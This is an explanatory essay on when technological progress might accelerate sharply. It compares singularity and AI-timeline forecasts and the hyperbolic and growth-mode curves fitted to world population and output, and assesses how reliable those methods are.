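# When might technological progress accelerate sharply? Forecasts from the 2030s to the 2070s, their methods and their reliability

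## What counts as a sharp acceleration

A sharp acceleration of technological progress is a rise in its pace to several times the recent rate within a few years. Mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have been predicting dates for such a change since the 1960s, many of them between the 2030s and the 2070s. Three of these dates, 2045, 2047 and 2052, often appear together but refer to different events. The American futurist Ray Kurzweil expects the "singularity" in 2045. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A curve that two physicists fitted to world population and output reaches infinity in 2052. The year 2045 is also the median date that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives for the full automation of remote work, as cited in Forethought's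 *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

### Good's loop and Vinge's singularity

The argument behind many of these forecasts comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, and his paper opens with the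 claim that human survival depends on building one early.

The argument has no timescale. It gives a reason why each machine could be better than the last, but doesn't specify how much better or how long each round of design takes. If the improvements shrink or the rounds get longer, the explosion may peter out.

The word "singularity" has a separate history. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge's own account centred on the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he thought might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and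 machines, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's case for a speed-up rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a change by whether animals live or die with it. Humans can test changes in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind able to run such simulations at much higher speed would be as far ahead of humans as humans are of natural selection, and could create still more intelligent minds even faster. He also stressed, as Good had not, that people's models of the world would stop working past this point and have to be discarded. His singularity is therefore a claim about both the speed of progress and the limits of prediction, of which a statistician could measure only the speed.

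One part can occur without the other. Vinge thought that progress without superhuman minds would bring a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed, and he did not count that as a singularity. An economist who tracks world output might well count it as an acceleration. Vinge also described a future without a singularity, in which computer hardware stops improving because people cannot automate the design work, and the world enters a golden age in which progress has ended.

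### Three shapes of growth

Vinge called his event "an exponential runaway", using "exponential" in its everyday sense, which is wrong for what he described. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes equally long. An economy that grows by 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, doubles in about 23 years. One that grows by 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years and grows some 400-fold in 23 years, but neither economy's percentage growth rate is rising.

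When the percentage rate itself rises with size, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that covers both cases. If A is the thing that grows, its increase per unit of time is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant and p sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. With p equal to 1, the equation gives an exponential. With p between 0 and 1, growth outpaces a straight line and falls short of an exponential. With p above 1, the curve is a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a definite date, its finite-time singularity.

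Under hyperbolic growth, output reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year today and p is 2, so that its growth rate is proportional to its size. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3, then 4.2, then 2.1. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, output reaches infinity after 33.3 years. The date depends heavily on p. With a starting growth rate of g, output reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)g) years, so lowering p from 2 to 1.5 moves the date from 33 years away to 67, even with the same 3% growth today.

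Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes output will become infinite. He treats the infinity as physicists treat singularities in their models, as a sign that some force missing from the equation must take over earlier. A hyperbola may still describe a stretch of history better than an exponential, just as an exponential can describe the early growth of an animal population that later levels off.

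Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever reaching infinity. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. An economy that started at 3% growth and doubled its growth rate every 20 years would pass 30% after about 66 years, but there would be no date of infinity to forecast. Ord also fills a gap in Good's argument by considering the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to its improved successor. However large each improvement is, the curve cannot become vertical unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new system always took at least three months, for example, progress could become very fast but could not reach infinity in finite time.

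The remaining shape is a step, in which output grows at one steady rate for a long time and then, after a fairly short transition, at a much faster steady rate. If annual growth stepped from 3% to 30%, the economy's doubling time would fall from 23 years to 2.6 and stay there. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential is a straight line, a hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical, and a step is two straight lines with a bend between them. During the bend, a step and a hyperbola can look much the same, so a few years of faster growth would not be enough for an observer to distinguish them.

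### What the forecasts put a date on

| Threshold | What has to happen | Cause or acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity on a fitted curve | A hyperbola drawn through past population or output becomes vertical | Neither: it marks where the model must fail |
| A new growth mode | The world economy settles into a much shorter doubling time | Acceleration |
| Explosive growth | World output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate | Acceleration, in output |
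| Tenfold technological improvement | Technology improves ten times as fast as before | Acceleration, in technology |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Possible cause |
| Automated AI research | AI systems replace the human researchers who build AI systems | Possible cause, which would speed up AI first |

A single curve can give several of these dates. In the economy with p equal to 2, the growth rate triples after 22 years, reaches 30% after 30 years, and becomes infinite after 33. Someone who took the last date as the start of the acceleration would place it more than a decade after the growth rate had tripled.

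Output and technology can also grow at different rates. Laboratories may produce new designs faster than anyone builds them, and output can rise because firms install more machines of the kind they already use.

The longest gaps are likely to be between a cause and its effects. Kurzweil, for instance, dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. Others have dated both kinds of event to the same year. A 1993 argument by Eder, included in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, gives 2035 for both, based on one extrapolation of when computers would match the human brain and another of when human population growth would reach a singularity. The first method dates a possible cause and the second a mathematical breakdown, so their agreement is not the confirmation it appears to be.

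One reason to expect a gap is that "AI as good as people" covers a series of milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has used several. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a company values so much that it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company could have an Automated Coder and still depend on people to choose its experiments.

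Forecasters disagree about how long AI will take to go from human-range to superhuman. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, expects a quick transition because a company with a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build better AI. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a wider estimate. It considers the time between AI being able to handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and the point when, in nine out of ten fields, some AI clearly outclasses the most brilliant people. It gives a 25% chance that this takes under a year, 50% that it takes under four years and 75% that it takes under ten. The essay gives a longer median for diffusion, the spread of human-range AI through the economy. If these estimates are right, superhuman AI will probably exist before firms have finished adopting human-range AI.

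Besides slow diffusion, the gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance at work holds back acceleration. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in messy daily work than the benchmarks suggest. AI may therefore pass a set of tests well before it replaces the people who do the job, though this evidence covers only current systems and does not rule out a later jump.

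An acceleration can also be confined to one industry. The AI company Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the loop that Good described) reports an estimate by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. A doubling at one company is much less than a tenfold rise in the growth of the world economy. It is relevant to what might cause such a rise, but the size of its effect outside the company remains uncertain.

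### How to read a date

Most of the dates quoted are medians, the years by which forecasters give the event a 50% chance. A forecaster whose median is 2047 thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2047 as by then. The median alone doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. Earlier in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a full probability distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which Forethought's essay analyses. The mode, or most likely single year, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. The median was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

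The same forecast can be reported as 2028, 2030 or "between 2027 and the 2050s", depending on who summarises it. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* group had postponed its predictions. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's own median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to late 2030. Running a forecasting model with the median value of every input can also produce a noticeably different date from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

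Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He uses the term "transformative AI" loosely, for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A doubling is a lower threshold than the tenfold rise in the table, and his date would be later if he raised it.

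Some medians are conditional on the event ever happening. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 60% chance of ever occurring, with a median date of 2050 if it does. The chance that it occurs by 2050 is then 30%, and that chance reaches 50% only well after 2050. If the forecaster had instead given it a 40% chance of ever occurring, the chance would never reach 50%.

In 2021, according to AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland gave transformative AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. The same forecast could be reported as 2060, its overall median, or as about 2050, its median assuming arrival this century. The second figure is the year by which the chance reaches one-third, half of the two-thirds total, estimated by drawing a straight line between his first two figures.

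The other common condition is that people don't deliberately slow AI development. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Mowshowitz put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%, and noted that all such dates move later if companies or governments agree to hold AI development back. If the chance is 60% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown is one in three, the overall chance is 40% plus the chance that a slowdown happens and the milestone arrives anyway. If governments did impose a pause and 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

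## Curves fitted to the history of population and output

Some forecasters date a singularity by fitting a hyperbola to estimates of world population or output over hundreds or thousands of years, then finding the year in which the curve becomes infinite. This method uses no information about computers or AI. The best-known results are 2026, 2047 and 2052.

### How a hyperbola gives a date

The simplest hyperbola for a population N in year t is

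N = C/(T − t)

where C is a constant and T is the year of infinity. The curve rises by C/(T − t)² a year, which equals N/(T − t), so its percentage growth rate is 1/(T − t). The population grows by 1% a year when 100 years remain, by 2% when 50 remain and by 10% when 10 remain. Because T − t equals C/N, the growth rate is also N/C, which makes this the case of Ord's equation where p is 2. N doubles whenever the time left halves, so each doubling takes half of the time remaining before T.

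If population follows the hyperbola, it is inversely proportional to the time left before T, so two population figures are enough to calculate that date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the paper behind the 2052 date, put world population at two billion in 1927 and three billion in 1960. Population grew by half between those years, so the time left must have shrunk by a third. That third was 33 years, so 99 years remained in 1927 and T is 2026.

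### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reached the same year with much more data. They worked at the University of Illinois, where Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, belonged to the department of electrical engineering. They began with the usual theory of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans were different because they communicate. People who share what they know can form coalitions, until the whole population plays as one side in a game against nature, and a bigger side should play it better. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population, in proportion to N^(1/k), and left the data to settle k. That assumption leads to

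N = K/(T − t)^k

which is the simple hyperbola again when k is 1.

For data they used 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and tried to exclude any that merely repeated another. They then chose the three constants that made the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. This gave a k of 0.990, a K of 179 billion and a T of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical gap between the curve and an estimate was about 7%. With k so close to 1, each doubling takes half of the time left. (The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

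The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the forecast's error range is eleven years wide. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), von Foerster chose the 13th partly because it was his birthday, and he did not mean the forecast entirely seriously.

As a check, Von Foerster and colleagues calculated what date earlier rulers would have got from the same formula, using the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the team's own estimate, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. This shows only that the fitted date had stabilised. They also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and got about 200,000 people a million years ago and a first human 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

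They made their forecast conditional, writing in the paper's subtitle that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has in the last two millennia. Because technology had fed a growing population for a hundred generations, they expected it to continue to do so, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race".

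The formula stayed fairly close to the actual population for three decades. It gives 3.5 billion people for 1974, when there were 4 billion, and 4.7 billion for 1987, when there were 5 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the formula came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall short of it in about 1993. The gap then widened quickly. Enikos, a Greek news site, quotes the independent researcher Ilya Nikitin's calculation that the formula gives about 96 billion people for 2025, when the actual number was 8.2 billion. Even if T moves to 2032, the far end of the error range, and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives about 25 billion for 2025.

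The growth rate had stopped rising long before population fell short of the forecast. Johansen and Sornette date its peak, 2.1% a year, to 1970. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts it in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026). On von Foerster's curve, growth was only about 1.7% in 1970 and did not reach 2.1% until about 1980. Population had therefore risen above the curve, which took more than twenty years to catch up after growth began to slow. In 1990, the forecast would have looked accurate to anyone who compared only the totals, although the acceleration it assumed had already ended.

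The two-point method shows the change sooner. The table applies it to Johansen and Sornette's dates for each billion and to the 2025 figure.

| Period | World population (billions) | Implied year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1804–1927 | 1 to 2 | 2050 |
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 | 2026 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 2039 |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 | 2059 |
| 1999–2025 | 6 to 8.2 | 2096 |

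The point at which the fitted curve implied infinity was 52 years away in 1987 and 71 years away in 2025. Researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" on 13 November 2026, when population growth was about half its peak.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which built on work by the demographer Ronald Lee, gave a more exact mechanism than von Foerster's loose idea of coalitions. More people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and for most of history more output fed more people.

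Johansen and Sornette set out the simplest version of Kremer's model in three equations, with L for population and A for the level of technology. First, output per person stays at subsistence, because any surplus food soon supports extra people. Second, output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of workers does not double the harvest. Third, technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to L, because each person has some chance of inventing something useful and everyone can use the invention.

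The first two equations limit population growth to (1−α)/α times the growth rate of technology, A. If α is one third, for example, technology that improves by 0.1% a year supports population growth of 0.2% a year. By the third equation, twice as many people make technology improve twice as fast, so the population growth rate doubles too. This growth rate is therefore proportional to N, which produces the simple hyperbola.

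Kremer tested this on population estimates that went back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated that the growth rate in each period rose with the population at its start to the power 1.22, where a power of 1 would mean exact proportionality. His theory also passed a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. While the Americas, Australia and Tasmania had no contact with Eurasia and Africa, technology should have advanced faster in the regions with more people, and it did. With so few regions, the ranking could have other causes, but it supports the link from people to ideas independently of the world curve.

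The mechanism alone does not imply a date. Lee's equations have similar feedback between population and technology but a different mathematical form. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that under these equations growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, as in Ord's example of an economy whose growth rate grows exponentially. Historical data can show that growth sped up, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a curve that becomes infinite in 2050 from one that never does.

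### 2052: a hyperbola with waves

Johansen and Sornette extended the method to output and share prices. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output for the same period, and several stock indices, including a reconstruction of the Dow Jones back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially. Fitting plain hyperbolas, without fixing in advance the date at which the curve becomes infinite, gave 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index. They considered these dates unreliable because curves with quite different dates fitted almost equally well.

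To narrow the range, Johansen and Sornette added waves to the formula, so that the data swing above and below the hyperbola. Each wave is shorter than the last by a constant ratio, about 2.8 in the population data, so the waves crowd together as the date approaches. They had found similar patterns in materials about to break and in share prices before crashes. Their best fit to population now gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. They then refitted the formula to eight versions of the data, each with a few points dropped from one end or the other. Seven of the results agreed fairly well, which gave the published 2052 ± 10. The eighth, from data that stopped at 1970, was clearly different. A still more elaborate formula, fitted to the Dow, gave 2053. It also put the Dow at 100,000 in 2026, a forecast they told readers to take with a "hand-full of salt".

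The waves cut the error of the population fit to about a quarter of what it was without them. But the formula with waves has seven adjustable constants instead of four, and the population series has few points, so the formula would fit better even if the waves were accidental. The ± 10 measures how far the date moves when a few data points are left out, and doesn't allow for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

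Johansen and Sornette found it remarkable that the curves fitted to population, output and share prices all gave about the same date. The agreement between population and output is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had been estimated independently. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of early world output are largely population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income.

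Johansen and Sornette also knew that population growth had been slowing for thirty years. They argued that real systems never reach a singularity because friction and finite size smooth it out. The growth rate peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted date of 2052. That gap is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, and they took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had already started. This makes the forecast hard to refute, since both faster and slower growth are consistent with it. The date marks an abrupt move to a new regime. Their candidates for that regime included a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, and the settlement of other planets, and only the last of these involved renewed acceleration.

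### 2047: a hyperbola with random shocks

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that allowed for accidents of history. He presented it in the technical paper and, in plainer language, in an essay, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In rough form, the equation is

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The term sY^B covers the output that people reinvest, and B measures how strongly the economy's size affects its growth. The constant δ allows for decay, such as lost knowledge. B corresponds to p − 1 in Ord's equation, so without decay or shocks any value above zero gives a hyperbola. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from models of share options, in which each random shock changes the starting point for everything that follows. An epidemic might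 delay the wheel by a thousand years, and every later invention with it.

His main data series starts in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people each produced $400 a year in 1990 dollars, or $1.6 billion in total. It ends in 2019 with total output of $73.6 trillion. The best-fit value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. Starting from the 2019 figure, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but this calculation assumes that the equation is right.

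*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by one of Roodman's colleagues, calculates that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

Random shocks make a large difference over long periods. When Roodman simulated history from 10,000 BCE, output reached infinity before 3000 BCE in one run and had not done so by 5000 CE in others. The median date was 1527. The model's forecast date looks precise only because the forecast starts from the known size of the economy in 2019, when little time remained before the curve reached infinity.

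Roodman then tested how well the model predicted later output when fitted only to earlier data. He fitted it to the figures up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he had refitted the model to include the earlier growth. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, but the industrial revolution produced a run of high ones and recent decades a run of low ones. Roodman concluded that the model leaves much out.

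He reads the infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast. It might expand enormously, most plausibly through AI, or it might shrink. The equation leaves out the time innovations take to spread, the limits on energy and natural resources, and the way people change their behaviour when conditions change. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth deplete them, output shot up and then collapsed. He wanted this evidence from long-run history to be considered alongside the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, not to replace it.

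Roodman's case for taking the curve seriously also draws on economic theory. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology, and often labour, grows at a fixed rate. In Roodman's example, growth in both depends on investment instead. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so over the next generation each input rises from 2 units to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates because the economy invests output in better technology, and everyone can use the same technology at once.

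### How the data affect the dates

Estimates for the distant past are rough. A set of error ranges that Roodman uses runs from 1% for the year 2000 to 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1, and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published series rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is only limited evidence of their accuracy because scholars have often copied and adjusted one another's figures. For dates before 1500 with no direct estimate of income per person, Roodman assumed that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think that it rose in Europe.

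These problems affect his date less than one might expect. The next table gives his median year of infinity for different data.

| Data | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (his preferred version) | 2047 |
| The same, with the oldest figures cut by almost two-thirds | 2050 |
| The same, with the oldest figures raised almost threefold | 2043 |
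| Output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred version, using data only up to 2000 | 2031 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE instead of output | 2175 |

Large changes to the oldest figures move the model's date for infinity by only three or four years, but adding the data from 2000 to 2019 delays it by sixteen, from 2031 to 2047. The model would have put infinity 31 years away in 2000, and in 2019 it still put it 28 years away. Roodman's fitted curve rises by more than 6% a year at 2019, but actual output had grown by an average of about 3.7% a year since 2000. If world growth stays near that rate, new data will keep delaying the date, as they did with von Foerster's. Fitting the model to population alone gives 2175, which shows how far the date can move when growth slows enough.

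The long record also contains fewer independent tests than its length suggests. A run of high results followed by a run of low ones may reflect only two events, the industrial revolution and the slowdown after it. The economist Robin Hanson fitted much the same history with a series of steady growth modes, each faster than the last, and his model never reaches infinity.

### The missing link from output to people

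The main reason for the slowdown is the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as societies develop. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in 2015–20, according to Roodman's paper. One explanation he cites is that technology raises the value of education, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. People still produce ideas and ideas still raise output, as in Kremer's loop, but additional output now makes people richer instead of more numerous.

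Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this accounts for both the long acceleration and what followed it. World growth sped up over ten thousand years while higher output still led to a larger population. Growth in output per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for the past 150 years. The essay on Roodman's model adds that new ideas probably become harder to find as the easier ones run out. Exponential population growth is then just enough to keep technology growing exponentially, which would explain why growth has not risen since 1880. The same reasoning implies that technological progress will slow if population stops growing.

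AI could restore the link. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay about von Foerster's curve, suggests that AI might let societies turn money into researchers, as they once turned food into people. More output would buy more computers to run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further, even without population growth. Johansen and Sornette show that, with a fixed population, technology and capital together can reach infinity in their equations even when neither could alone, if the combined feedback into research is strong enough. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, say that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

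This reply makes another acceleration more plausible, because the historical record suggests that the loop worked when it was complete, but it does not make the forecast dates more reliable. The curves were fitted to centuries in which adding a researcher meant raising a child, which took about two decades, so they cannot show how quickly a company could add AI researchers or how much those researchers would discover. If AI restores the loop, growth could accelerate well before 2047 or well after it, depending on when AI can do research without people and how fast new ideas become harder to find.

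## Earlier jumps in growth, milestone lists and base rates

Some forecasters treat the next acceleration as another event of a kind that has happened before. They count the earlier cases, measure the gaps between them and work out when another would be due, without needing to know what will cause it. The estimate depends on which past events they group together and on whether they measure the gaps in years, economic growth or research effort.

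### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson started from DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. He fitted a few exponentials to the data, one for each growth mode, whereas Roodman later used a single curve.

If x is the output of an old mode and y that of a new one, total output in the version Hanson prefers is

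(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a simple sum. A higher value makes the switch between modes sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which grew alongside farming and helped to improve it.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output due to the mode |
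|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The farming economy doubled about 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Hanson's third case was animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years; the hunting economy doubled roughly 150 times as fast. He then assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of these three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

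Hanson dated the change by counting doublings of output instead of years, because a bigger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode. Transitions should then come after a certain amount of growth. By 2000, industry had already brought more doublings than hunting or farming had, so the expected dates were in the past, at 1976 and 1996. If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, the date would be 2072. Hanson also tried counting only from the year when a mode becomes dominant. Industry would then run for another 7.6 or 8.9 doublings of 6.3 years each after 2020, until about 2067 or 2075, or until 2120 with 16 doublings.

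A plain sum of exponentials fits the history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. But it needs four modes, including one with a 58-year doubling time that Hanson found hard to interpret. With this model, the sample dates for the next transition run from 1963 to 2162, and the new doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years.

Hanson's conclusions also changed as he worked. In June 1998 he announced a first result in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a new growth mode within about 50 years with a doubling time between one month and four years. That same month he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment. Historical trends in that model put fast growth about a century and a half away. By May 2000 he found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change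 was likely within a century. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the evidence "weakly suggests" one.

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) repeats the argument with rounder numbers. Industry had by then doubled output ten times, so a transition was either overdue or, going by the comparison with brains, due by about 2075. That date requires the six remaining doublings to take about 11 years each. At the article's own doubling time of 15 years, they would take until 2098, and at the more recent pace of about 23 years, they would take until 2146. Hanson also wrote that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would make the economy double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so his range fits the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years better.

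### What two transitions can support

Hanson's method assumes that each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the next has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the two known ones, because any of the three is equally likely to be the middle value. Adding brain growth as a third case raises the chance to one half, but Hanson concedes that brain size doesn't translate directly into output. Two past transitions also can't establish that there will be another, and Hanson acknowledges that growth might already be near its fundamental limits.

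Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-mode sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth and had full industrial growth arriving in 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed. He concluded that the method predicts timing less well than growth rates.

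The projected growth rates have also been too high so far. Hanson's preferred equation implies that world output should have grown by more than 5% a year between 2000 and 2020, on the way to more than 11%, but it grew by about 3.7% a year.

The early data are another weakness. Only two population estimates cover the time before 10,000 BCE, and in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are poor. His curves also have eight adjustable constants, compared with two or three for a hyperbola, so a closer fit is to be expected. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, systematically tests how well the models fit.

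Hanson's description of how a mode begins may be the more useful part of his account. A small part of the economy grows at the new rate long before total output does. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Computer hardware was doubling every year or two when he wrote. But most fast-growing sectors slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them, so fast growth in one sector is weak evidence that a new mode has begun. Because wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, Hanson thought an innovation would have to replace or greatly improve human labour to change the overall rate, and he suggested computer copies of human brains as a candidate.

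### Turning points since the Milky Way

Other researchers use many more than two transitions, which they take from the history of life or of the universe. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) compares two such lists. One, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, has 20 entries, from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The other, by the forecaster Theodore Modis, has 27, from the first stars of the Milky Way to the internet. Kurzweil used Modis's list for one of his charts.

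Korotayev, a Moscow social scientist, turned each gap into a rate. Modis dates the industrial revolution to 225 years ago and modern physics to 100 years ago. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 1/125 of a turning point per year. A hyperbola fitted to all the rates in Modis's list gave

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. This means about one turning point per thousand years around the year 29, and one per century around 1829. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with infinity in 2027.

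Korotayev at first had serious doubts about both lists, including their choice of events and dates. He changed his mind because Panov and Modis had worked independently, with no source in common, yet the same simple formula fitted both series with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The dates also matched von Foerster's.

But the way people choose milestones can create this pattern on its own. Suppose someone picks events from 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago, each half as long ago as the one before. The gaps are 200, 100 and 50 years, so the rate of events x years ago is 2/x per year. This is Korotayev's formula, with the present as the year when the rate becomes infinite. Modis's list roughly follows the same halving, with events 4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion, 430 million and 210 million years ago and, at the recent end, 225, 100 and 50 years ago.

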